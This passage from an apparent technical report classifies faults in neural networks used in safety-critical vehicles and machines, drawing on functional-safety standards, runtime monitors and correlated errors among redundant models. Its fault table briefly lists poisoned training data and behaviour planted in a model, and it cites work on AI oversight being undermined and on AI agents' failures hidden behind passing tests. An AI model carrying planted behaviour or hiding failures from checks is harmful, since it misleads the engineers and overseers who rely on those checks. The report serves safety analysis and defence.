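Their figures for continuous operation are about right, though rounding makes them nearly three times too strict. The on-demand figures are wrong. They match the standard's hourly limits for continuous operation, so the researchers probably used the wrong column and labelled the numbers as failures per second. The standard's on-demand limits are probabilities that the function fails when needed, and converting them into failures per second requires knowing how often the function is needed.

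Meyers and colleagues also describe levels 1 and 2 as generally unacceptable for safety-critical systems, but IEC 61508 uses them where a smaller reduction in risk is enough. Meyers and colleagues assume that each component must meet the required level by itself, whereas the standard assigns a level to a safety function, which several components may carry out together. For a car that has to obey stop signs, the function would include the memory as well as the network.

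## Whether a wrong prediction counts as a fault

Suppose a car uses a neural network to detect pedestrians, and the network misclassifies about one image in 100, as its developers expected. One of these errors occurs at dusk, when the network misses a man in a dark coat standing in front of a dark hedge. The camera and the processor are working, nobody can find a bug in the code, and the training data included thousands of correctly labelled pedestrians at dusk.

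Under the 2004 definitions, missing the pedestrian is a failure of the network and an error in the car. The definitions also say that a fault is the cause of an error, so there should be a fault somewhere, but nothing has broken and nobody can identify a mistake.

Engineers can't correct every wrong prediction, so they have to decide which ones to trace and correct and which to tolerate. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, puts the limit for the most critical systems at about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. A network with 99 per cent accuracy makes mistakes far more often than that, though most of them are harmless.

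### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 and its automotive counterpart, ISO 26262, divide failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure occurs when, for example, a part wears out, and engineers can estimate how often this will happen. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) repeats the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. A programming mistake is a typical cause.

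Engineers usually calculate a probability only for random hardware failures. For systematic failures, they use prescribed methods, which are stricter where the risk is greater. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) count 75 software development techniques in that standard. Some do not apply to a trained network, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

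The network's failure to see the man is a random hardware failure if a flipped bit caused it, and a systematic failure if a programmer entered a wrong setting. When nothing has broken, "systematic" still seems the better label, because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. Given the same picture again, the car would miss the man again unless someone changed the network's weights or the software around it.

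The "certain cause" is hard to identify, since nobody can say which of millions of weights, or which missing training picture, was responsible. The timing also looks random, because a man in a dark coat may stand in front of a dark hedge at any time. A failure rate can therefore make sense for a network, but it depends on which scenes the car encounters and how often. The same network may fail at a different rate in a sunny city than in a country with long winter evenings.

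As Salay and colleagues point out, ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. If a network is as accurate as its developers promised, arguably it has not malfunctioned when it makes a wrong prediction, and any resulting danger falls outside the standard.

### Functional insufficiencies

ISO 21448 is meant to cover such cases. It deals with risks from foreseeable misuse and from functional insufficiencies, which are limits in a system's specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing has broken. A triggering condition is something in the input that exposes the insufficiency. In the example, the insufficiency may be that the network is poor at detecting dark figures against dark backgrounds, and the triggering condition is the combination of coat, hedge and dusk.

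This pair resembles the vulnerability and the external fault of the 2004 taxonomy, except that a triggering condition doesn't have to be a fault. In this example, neither the man's actions nor the dusk was a fault. Fog also counts as a triggering condition under ISO 21448, though it fits none of the 2004 taxonomy's 31 fault classes.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) maps the faults of sensors that observe a car's surroundings onto the two automotive standards. A light detector's loss of sensitivity is a random hardware failure, and a crash in the sensor's built-in software is a systematic one, so both come under ISO 26262. Fog that scatters light and dirt on a radar's cover come under ISO 21448. Some cases come under both standards, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses and blurs the picture. A sensor that drifts out of calibration with age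 may come under either, depending on the safety analysis.

Saying that the network missed the man because of a functional insufficiency is circular if the miss is the only evidence for the insufficiency. The concept becomes useful when it predicts other misses. Engineers can test the network on 500 other dark figures against dark backgrounds. If it misses 60, they have found a weakness they can describe and reduce. If it misses five, its usual rate of one in 100, the coat and the hedge were probably not the reason it missed the man.

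### Newer documents for AI

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends the automotive scheme to AI. It covers three sources of dangerous behaviour in a vehicle's AI: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. An unexplained miss would presumably count as an output insufficiency. According to the introduction, the document adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, and adds a causal model of how insufficiencies in AI arise. It also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

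TR 5469, published in January 2024, applies to all industries and classifies AI by how well engineers can assure its safety. ISO/IEC (2024) distinguish three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology with existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but additional requirements and methods can make up the difference.
- Class III: no known methods can reduce the risk sufficiently.

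One network can contain parts from different classes. The C++ library that does its arithmetic may belong to Class I, while the trained model more likely belongs to Class II or III. If the network missed the man because of a bug in the library, engineers could use ordinary software methods to find and prevent such bugs. If the trained model missed him without such a bug, they would need additional evidence of the model's safety, and for a Class III model nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough.

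TR 5469 is purely informative, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), will contain requirements. The German standards body DIN's page on Part 1 describes that part as a companion to existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

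The table compares these divisions with the five names for sources of faults. The standards do not make this comparison, so the entries are interpretations.

| Source | IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Systematic failure | Functional insufficiency | Systematic error or output insufficiency | Systematic failure |
| External | No separate category | Triggering condition or foreseeable misuse | May trigger an output insufficiency | Changes in the environment |
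| Natural | Random hardware failure | Triggering condition, such as fog | Random hardware error, or a trigger | Random hardware failure or environmental change |
| Software | Systematic failure | Functional insufficiency, if the trained model is too weak | Systematic error or output insufficiency | Depends on the technology class |
| Malicious | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category | Malicious inputs |

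The rows for development and software are nearly the same because these standards focus more on how to prevent a failure than on when its cause arose. Only TR 5469 covers malice separately, in a clause on malicious inputs. BSI, the British standards body, reports that the new series will also cover how security threats affect the safety of AI.

Malice needs separate treatment because an attacker chooses when and where to act, so engineers cannot use ordinary traffic to estimate how often an attack will occur. If the man's coat had a printed pattern that hid him from the network, they could describe the pattern as a triggering condition but could not estimate its frequency this way.

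### What researchers count as a fault

Salay and colleagues argue that machine learning has some faults of its own but no new ways to fail, or failure modes. Faults in a network's layout, learning algorithm or training set have no equivalent in ordinary programs. Other faults are conventional, even if they seem specific to networks. For example, if a connection inside a network changes at random during use, the cause is a fault in the software that runs the network. Any of these faults can only raise the error rate, so the network gives an incorrect output for some input. Most ordinary software fails in the same way, so a car that receives no warning about the man is in the same position whether a badly trained network or a badly written program missed him.

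"Incorrect output for some input" is so broad, though, that it hides differences that matter for safety. A program with a wrong distance limit may miss everyone more than 40 metres away, and an engineer who reads the code can predict this. A network may miss people in dark coats along with a few others who have nothing obvious in common. Salay and colleagues partly answer this objection by warning that engineers must assume a learned component will fail periodically. Their claim is strongest when applied only to what happens in the car after a miss, because that doesn't depend on what caused the miss.

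To limit the harm, they recommend redundancy, such as two pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets. If only one misses the man, the disagreement reveals a possible failure. They also suggest simple rules, such as requiring a pedestrian to be less than nine feet tall. Such a rule can reject a lamp post the network mistook for a person, but it can't recover a person the network missed.

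Humbatova and colleagues, who built their taxonomy from developers' problem reports and interviews, look for faults in the developers' work. They point out that a network whose code has no bugs can still misbehave because of wrong training settings or an unrepresentative training set. Both examples involve a human mistake. If a fault always requires one, the missed pedestrian points to a fault only if the developers did something wrong, such as collecting too few pictures of people in dark clothes.

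*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) uses the same taxonomy to label the differences between faulty programs and their repaired versions. In effect, the fault is whatever the repair changed. This definition works for a program that somebody has already repaired, but not for a miss that nobody knows how to prevent.

It is also doubtful that a wrong prediction always requires a human mistake. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, describe three errors inherent in machine learning. They use "error" here in its statistical sense, which is different from Laprie's. Each is a distance between two functions, where a function is a rule that assigns an output to every input:

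- Approximation error is the distance between the ideal function and the closest one that the network could represent with any weights.
- Estimation error is the distance between that closest function and the best one achievable with the training set.
- Optimization error is the distance between the best achievable function and the one that training actually finds.

Any of these could explain the missed pedestrian. The network may be too small to separate the coat from the hedge, the training set may contain no similar scene, or training may have stopped at weights that are good but not the best. Almost every network has some error of each kind, however careful its developers were.

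A defender of the human-mistake view could reply that people chose the network's size, training data and training method. But if every imperfect choice is a mistake, every network has a fault, and the word "fault" no longer distinguishes careless work from careful work. The Tempe crash raised the same problem, and the same test helps here. The missing pictures are a fault if the developers could have known they needed them and had a workable way to collect them.

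Burton's model does not require a mistake at all. Burton adapts the chain of fault, error and failure from Avižienis and colleagues, and puts an insufficiency in the trained model where the fault would be:

1. A limitation in the training data or the network's architecture causes an insufficiency in the model.
2. An input with a triggering condition exposes the insufficiency.
3. The model gives a wrong output.
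4. Later processing fails to compensate for it well enough, which can lead to an unsafe action.

For the missed pedestrian, the chain might start with too few pictures of dark clothes and end with the car driving on. Engineers can break the chain before release by adding pictures or changing the architecture. During use, the software can break it by repeating the calculation in a different way, checking whether the result is plausible, or suppressing outputs for unfamiliar inputs. Bugs and hardware faults in the computer that runs the network can start a similar chain, but Burton leaves these to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262.

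The model fits the example well because it allows for a cause for which no one is to blame. But it makes the fault harder to identify, because an engineer can't point to the location of an insufficiency as they can to the faulty line in the infusion pump's program. And if nearly every network has insufficiencies, finding one does not show that a network is unsafe.

Burton proposes setting limits in the safety requirement. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague, so engineers have to specify what a pedestrian is, how far away and how well hidden one may be, and how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate. An insufficiency then matters only if it makes the network exceed those limits. The limits can themselves be wrong, like the pump's two-digit specification. A requirement would also be insufficient if a network could meet it while missing everyone in a dark coat.

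*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) and *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* take the narrowest position, that a single misclassification does not necessarily indicate a bug, because no trained model can guarantee complete accuracy. This is sound advice for developers, who would waste a lot of time looking for a bug behind every misclassification. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a particular misclassification had no identifiable cause, and a manufacturer could use the argument to dismiss any accident as bad luck.

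A pattern of misses is much better evidence of a fault than a single miss. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 100 overall, but five out of 50 people in wheelchairs. If its true miss rate for wheelchair users were also one in 100, and the misses were independent, five or more would occur by chance only about once in 7,000 such tests. The developers would have good reason to look for a fault, although an analyst who checks hundreds of groups will find some odd results by chance.

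Other writers apply the label to the wrong output itself. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, count a missed object as a defect of the network, whatever its cause. By contrast, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* defines failure to include a system's inability to perform "within specified limits". If the specification allows one miss in 100, missing the pedestrian may not count as a failure. This definition is reasonable for judging a network's overall performance, but it would be a poor reason to stop investigating why the car missed the pedestrian.

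### When a failure probability is justified

If engineers treat the miss as an insufficiency, they can argue statistically that such misses are rare enough. Burton writes that ISO 21448 requires numerical acceptance criteria and related targets for testing. The simplest evidence is a measured failure rate:

λ = (tested inputs that meet the assumptions but break the guarantee) / (all tested inputs that meet the assumptions).

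The network passes if 1 − λ is greater than AC, the lowest acceptable probability of a correct output. This formula gives every tested input the same weight, which can be misleading. Suppose a network misclassifies 45 of 9,000 daytime pictures and 50 of 1,000 night-time ones. Its measured error rate is 0.95 per cent, so it passes if the limit is 1 per cent. But for a car that takes half its pictures at night, the expected error rate is 2.75 per cent, nearly three times the limit.

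The probability of repeated misses is also easy to underestimate. Suppose the car can avoid the man unless the network misses him in ten consecutive pictures, and each miss has a probability of 0.01. The coat and the hedge look much the same in all ten pictures, so a network that misses him in the first will probably miss him in the rest. The probability of ten misses in a row could therefore be close to 0.01. If the misses were independent, it would be 10^−20, which would seem to satisfy any safety standard. Engineers can often treat separate hardware parts as failing independently, but they can't assume this for successive predictions by one network.

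Burton wants test pictures to represent real conditions and to be good at revealing failures, but these aims can conflict. Sahu and Carlan deliberately look for difficult pictures and expect measured performance to fall as they add them. Their method is useful for finding weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate would probably overestimate the rate in ordinary driving. To estimate that rate, engineers would need either a separate representative test or a way to weight the difficult pictures by how often they occur.

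### When a correction is necessary

If the cause of a wrong prediction is known and easy to remove, developers should remove it rather than use statistics to argue that the error is tolerable. For example, if someone labelled pedestrians in dark coats as hedges, the developers should correct the labels even if the network meets its target. Tolerating a miss is easier to justify when they have looked for a cause without finding one and the overall error rate is acceptable.

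If the rate is too high, more training data may help, but Salay and colleagues doubt that better training sets alone can meet the strictest safety requirements. They therefore want the surrounding system to tolerate the network's faults. Burton expects that many applications will also need narrower limits on where and when the system operates. In the example, the car might drive itself only in daylight.

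Correcting a network can also undermine earlier evidence of its safety. An engineer who repairs one line of a well-structured program can often show that the rest still works as before. But Salay and colleagues warn that training on changed data can produce a very different network, which makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments. After developers add pictures of dark coats and retrain, the new network may detect the man by the hedge but miss other people whom the old one detected, so they have to measure its failure rate again.

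## Where the categories overlap and what they are used for

An unexplained wrong prediction may have no identifiable fault behind it, but most of the documented cases have an identified or suspected fault. Comparing those faults makes it easier to see where the five categories overlap.

| Fault | Phase | Boundary | Cause | Dimension | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320: particle strike (hypothesised) | Operational | External | Natural | Hardware | Nonmalicious |
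| A320: weakness in software L104 | Development | Internal | Human-made | Software | Nonmalicious |
| Uber: hard braking suppressed | Development | Internal | Human-made | Software | Nonmalicious |
| Uber: inattentive operator | Operational | External | Human-made | Software, if either | Nonmalicious |
| Waymo: priority rule | Development | Internal | Human-made | Software | Nonmalicious |
| Waymo: remote assistant's wrong answer | Operational | External | Human-made | Software | Nonmalicious |
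| Tesla, 2021: chip communication | Development | Internal | Human-made | Software | Nonmalicious |
| Tesla, 2023 onwards: fog or glare | Operational | External | Natural | Unclear | Nonmalicious |
| Tesla: poor visibility not detected (alleged) | Development | Internal | Human-made | Software | Nonmalicious |
| Worn GPU | Operational | Internal | Natural | Hardware | Nonmalicious |
| Rowhammer attack | Operational | External | Human-made | Hardware | Malicious |
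| Graphics memory's susceptibility to Rowhammer | Development | Internal | Human-made | Hardware | Nonmalicious |
| Poisoned text, for the training operation | Operational | External | Human-made | Software | Malicious |
| Planted behaviour, for the finished model | Development | Internal | Human-made | Software | Malicious |
| Altered road sign | Operational | External | Human-made | Software | Malicious |
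| Network's susceptibility to altered signs | Development | Internal | Human-made | Software | Nonmalicious |

Six of the sixteen faults are classified as development, internal, human-made, software and nonmalicious. They include a trade-off that Uber made knowingly and a communication fault that Tesla introduced by mistake, so two faults can have the same classification from all five viewpoints and little else in common.

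### Four reasons for overlap

Some of the overlap is harmless. The Rowhammer attack is both external and malicious, and an analyst can use both labels because "external" describes where the attack came from and "malicious" describes what the attacker wanted.

In other incidents, two category names apply because there were two faults. If a particle did hit the A320's computer, the strike was a natural fault and the weakness in L104 was a software fault, so the incident belongs in both categories. The table contains several such pairs because an external fault usually needs a vulnerability to do harm. Avižienis and colleagues note that investigators often trace a system failure to several coexisting faults.

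The categories are competing explanations only when different sources could have caused the same error. A particle, a worn circuit or an attacker can each give a weight the same enormous value, and usually only one of them is responsible. The same ambiguity occurs in conventional programs, where some programming mistakes take effect only under a rare combination of conditions, such as heavy load and unlucky timing. Engineers often can't reproduce the resulting error, just as they can't reproduce one from a passing hardware disturbance, so Avižienis and colleagues group the two as intermittent faults. The Qantas investigators similarly could not determine what had caused the false spikes.

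Neural networks also produce combinations that the 2004 list leaves out, and then the difficulty lies in the scheme rather than in the evidence.

### Three cases that do not fit the list

An analyst can try to fit a new case into the 31 classes by moving the system boundary or treating the case as two faults. Avižienis and colleagues did not discuss the three cases below, so the judgements about them are this report's.

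Fog has no class because it is a natural fault that affects only data, and moving the boundary doesn't change this. If the boundary surrounds only the network and leaves the camera outside, the foggy picture is an external fault, but it is still natural and still affects only data. If the boundary includes the road, the fog becomes internal, but the only internal natural faults that the list allows during use are forms of physical deterioration.

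Treating the case as two faults works better, because the software's failure to recognise fog has its own class. The fog needs a class only if it lies outside the ODD, in which case Dario and colleagues would count it as an interaction fault.

The closest existing class is external natural faults, which Avižienis and colleagues say include disturbances that enter through a system's inputs, such as noise on an input line. Fog resembles noise in some ways, but noise distorts the signal, whereas a working camera in fog delivers an accurate picture of fog. Adding a class for natural faults that affect data would be clearer.

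Both methods work for poisoned public data. If we treat the training operation and the finished model as separate systems, each of the two faults in the table has a class.

The taxonomy already covers some faults that developers bring in from elsewhere. Avižienis and colleagues discuss off-the-shelf components, which may arrive with unknown bugs, under development faults. Public text could count as such a component, but a component usually has a supplier who can correct it, while nobody is responsible for the public web as a whole. Their description of the development environment lists natural phenomena, developers, tools, and production and test facilities, but no outsiders who supply material without the developer's knowledge. Calling the planted behaviour "internal" is correct for the finished model, but an analyst who stops there will overlook how the behaviour got into it.

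**Learning during use.** A model that keeps learning after release is the hardest of the three cases. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021) warn in *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* that such a model may move away from the version its developers tested. For example, a hospital delivery robot might adjust its weights every night using corrections staff made during the day. If a new porter keeps marking glass doors as open corridors, the robot might drive into one after a week.

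The taxonomy supports two answers about when the fault arose. If the nightly learning is maintenance, the bad weights are a development fault. But Avižienis and colleagues write that maintenance involves an external agent, such as a repairer or someone who reloads the software remotely. The robot changes its own weights, so by this test its learning is not maintenance and the bad weights are an operational fault.

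If the learning program is separate from the driving program, drawing a system boundary between them resolves the conflict. The learning program is then an external agent that modifies the driving program every night, so the driving program has a development fault. The learning program is itself in use, so the porter's wrong corrections are an operational, external fault for it.

This separation becomes artificial if the robot changes its weights after every correction. It then makes more sense to treat the weights as part of the system's changing state. A harmful weight is then an error, like a flipped bit, caused by two faults that the taxonomy can classify, namely the porter's corrections and a learning rule that accepted them without a check. The taxonomy therefore still works, but the analyst must first decide whether the weights belong to the robot's design or to its state, and the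 taxonomy has no rule for deciding this.

The viewpoints can describe fog and poisoned data, but the list of combinations leaves them out. Humbatova and colleagues distinguish enumerative classification, in which the classes are fixed in advance, from faceted classification, in which separate attributes can be combined and extended. They rejected the enumerative approach for their own taxonomy because listing every class is difficult in a field that is still changing. An analyst can likewise combine the viewpoints and classify fog as operational, external, natural, software and nonmalicious, although the 2004 list has no such class. This does not resolve the robot example, because the phase depends on what counts as the system.

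Myllyaho and colleagues describe machine-learning systems as faulty "not by design, but by paradigm". They argue that traditional models of fault tolerance cannot capture the resulting errors. But the remedies they discussed with five software architects were mostly familiar, such as checking inputs, limiting outputs and switching to a backup. These remedies seem to transfer to neural networks more easily than the fault categories do.

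### Matching remedies to sources

Avižienis and colleagues divide the ways of making a system dependable into four groups. The infusion pump that stored only two digits of the rate can illustrate them:

- Fault prevention keeps faults from arising. A programming rule could require enough storage for every permitted rate.
- Fault tolerance avoids failure although a fault is present. The pump could compare the stored rate with the keyed one and sound an alarm.
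- Fault removal finds and corrects faults. A tester could enter 120 and notice the mistake.
- Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they may cause. The manufacturer could estimate how often nurses enter three-digit rates.

The source of a fault largely determines which of these will work. The entries below are mostly inferences from the cases.

| Source | Prevention | Tolerance | Removal | Forecasting |
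|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Better specifications and training data | A second channel with a different design | Testing, then correction or retraining | Difficult; needs representative tests |
| External | A narrower ODD; training for operators | Input checks; handover to a driver or a simpler controller | Usually possible only for the vulnerability | Possible if engineers know how often the condition occurs |
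| Natural | Shielding; better components | Error-correcting memory; identical spare parts | Replacement of worn or defective parts | Often good, from field data or radiation tests |
| Software | Programming rules; checks on data | Different programs; a restart for rare timing mistakes | An update | Difficult, as for development |
| Malicious | Access control; screening of data | Isolation; detection of intruders | Removal of planted code or data; repair of the vulnerability | Poor, because attackers choose when to act |

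A fault with several names needs remedies from several rows. The Rowhammer attack, for example, calls for access control as well as error-correcting memory.

The classification also helps customers decide what to ask for. Avižienis and colleagues expect a system's specification to state which classes of fault the system must withstand. In 2004, they considered it unfeasible or not meaningful to calculate probabilities for accidental development faults and deliberate attacks, because no accepted theory supported such calculations. This is one reason aerospace specifications list the types and numbers of faults a system must tolerate instead of relying only on a failure probability.

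Sometimes the response to a fault hardly depends on its source. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* says that when an input exceeds what a network can withstand, the surrounding system has to limit the damage. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for an inverted pendulum and a small rover. A neural network normally controls the machine, while a monitor checks its physical state, such as the rover's speed and its distance from obstacles. If the state becomes dangerous, a simple conventional controller takes over. The monitor can respond in the same way whether the cause is an unfamiliar scene, an attack or a late output.

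Engineers also need to consider the source of a fault when they ask what could disable both controllers. Nesti and colleagues run both on one chip to save space, weight and power, and separate them with software. The separation protects the simple controller from faults in the software around the network, but a chip failure could stop both controllers. The monitor also has to act early enough for the simple controller to recover. Designers decide when it acts, so a mistake in that timing would be a development fault.

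### Two channels with a shared cause

A channel is a complete path from input to decision, such as a camera, a computer and its program. Suppose a car has two channels for emergency braking, and each fails once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the car has to brake). If either channel can stop the car, a collision happens only when both fail on the same demand. If they fail independently, the probability of this is 10^−4 × 10^−4 = 10^−8, or once in 100 million demands.

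Now suppose that 10 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, which makes them common-cause failures. With p for the failure probability of one channel and β for the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 10^−5 + 8.1 × 10^−9 ≈ 10^−5.

The two channels fail together about once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. The second channel therefore makes the car only ten times safer, rather than the 10,000 times safer it would otherwise be. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a third channel would barely help if the same cause disabled it too. Halving β would halve the risk. The 10 per cent figure is assumed for the example.

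To estimate β, engineers must know which sources of fault the channels share. Identical channels share every programming mistake, but Avižienis and colleagues note that they can still cope with mistakes that seldom recur if the system returns to an earlier state and tries again. Myllyaho and colleagues excluded voting among copies of one model from their study because they saw no added value in it. They are right about faults from bad training, which every copy shares, but copies on separate chips can still outvote a flipped bit in one of them.

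Separate designs do not guarantee independent failures either. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson compared versions of a program that different people had written to the same specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have by chance, and that a few kinds of mistake accounted for most of these joint failures. The paper also cites later work that found that using several versions can be worthwhile even if their failures are not independent.

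Programs written by language models have the same weakness. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a puzzle for which 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 patterns. The variety was mostly superficial because most programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

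### How often networks make the same mistakes

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors among seven object detectors on pictures from a driving simulator. For each picture, they listed every real object and every false detection. They then calculated the share of this list that all the detectors in a group got wrong, and averaged it over the pictures:

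shared errors = average of |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |O|.

E₁ and E₂ are the mistakes of two detectors, and O is the whole list. The table gives results for three of the 21 pairs. The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures. Adding the first two columns gives the sum of the two detectors' error rates, and the product of those rates is at most the square of half that sum.

| Pair | At least one wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
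|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 32.2% | 7.1% | At most 3.9% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 29.8% | 15.8% | At most 5.2% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 23.2% | 14.5% | At most 3.6% |

If the detectors in each pair had equal error rates, β would be about 0.25 for the first pair, 0.67 for the second and 0.76 for the third. All three are well above the 10 per cent in the braking example.

Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different designs share fewer errors. The two YOLO models, which belong to the same family, fit this pattern, but SSD and YOLOv5n shared the most errors of all 21 pairs despite being from different families. Engineers therefore have to measure the overlap rather than infer it from the design.

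Using more detectors reduced the shared errors but did not eliminate them. Five different models were all wrong on the same 4.4 per cent of cases, and no voting rule can recover the right answer when every model is wrong. When one model was given pictures from five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre, it was wrong in all five views in 9.7 per cent of cases. Voting can also discard correct answers. On a standard accuracy score where 1 is perfect, a vote among four models scored 0.609, only slightly better than the best single model at 0.588, and adding a fifth model lowered the score to 0.559. These detectors make far more mistakes than a safety system could tolerate, and β may be different for better ones.

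In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer departure from chance in medical images. They trained five network designs to identify skin diseases, and all five misclassified the same 823 images. If each network's mistakes had been spread randomly over the images, the expected number would have been about 0 to 3.

That calculation assumes that every image is equally difficult, so the result shows that some images are harder than others but not why. All five networks were trained on the same collection of images, and three belonged to one family. The images themselves were also part of the cause. Experienced dermatologists correctly diagnosed only 29.6 per cent of a sample of the difficult images, compared with 66.2 per cent of images that all the networks had classified correctly. Some of the difficult images were blurred.

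Distinguishing external faults from development faults helps in choosing a remedy. A blurred picture is an external fault that reaches every network, and the remedy is a better picture. A gap in shared training data is a development fault, and a network trained on other data might compensate for it.

Running the same model again does little to catch its errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models that process both images and text on following paths through images, running each model three times. Agreement between runs on which images a model got right ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a different model caught 9 of 23 errors by GPT-6.1, while another run of GPT-6.1 caught 6. The different model was expected to catch more, but a difference of three errors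 is very little evidence.

Better models may also become less independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes grew more similar as their capabilities increased. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even models with different weaknesses can fail together if they rely on the same corrupted search index or sensor data. The corrupted data are then an external common cause, and replacing one of the models would not remove it.

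### Whether analysts classify faults alike

If the classification is to guide remedies, different analysts should classify the same fault the same way. The evidence on whether they do is indirect because the studies below used schemes other than the 2004 viewpoints. Their results also vary widely.

In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) used defects that reviewers had found in code to test a classification scheme derived from IBM's work. They judged the scheme generally repeatable, but also examined which categories people confused and suggested an improvement. By contrast, a post on the blog Shape of Code calculates agreement among five people who classified 962 defects in one dataset and 675 in another. Agreement was only 0.26 to 0.33 on a version of kappa for several raters. They seem to have classified defects by impact, which may be harder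 to judge than origin.

Practice and discussion can greatly improve agreement on how to classify faults. In *Not All Bugs Are the Same* (2019), agreement on the root causes of bugs rose from 0.65 to 0.76 and then 0.96 over three sessions, on a scale similar to kappa. The researchers were developing their categories at the same time, so part of the increase may come from better definitions rather than better judgement.

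Two newer studies reported intermediate kappa values. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), two researchers independently assessed 35 suspected silent failures of AI agents. Kappa was 0.66 for the category and 0.63 for whether the case was a silent failure at all, so the two judgments were apparently about equally difficult.

*Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026) compared an AI system's labels for 55 industrial software defects with those of a senior manager who had not seen the AI's labels. The two agreed on the origin of 80 per cent of the defects, with a kappa of 0.76. In a separate review, most corrections moved a defect between neighbouring origins, such as server code and the database.

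Some categories within the 2004 viewpoints are hard to tell apart in borderline cases. Analysts would probably agree that a cosmic ray is natural and that a logic bomb is malicious. They would be more likely to disagree about a wrong setting entered around the time of acceptance, or about an operator whom one analyst places inside the system and another outside. Agreeing on the system boundary first could prevent some of these disagreements. But analysts can agree and still be wrong, for example if they both mistakenly attribute a failure to a particle strike.
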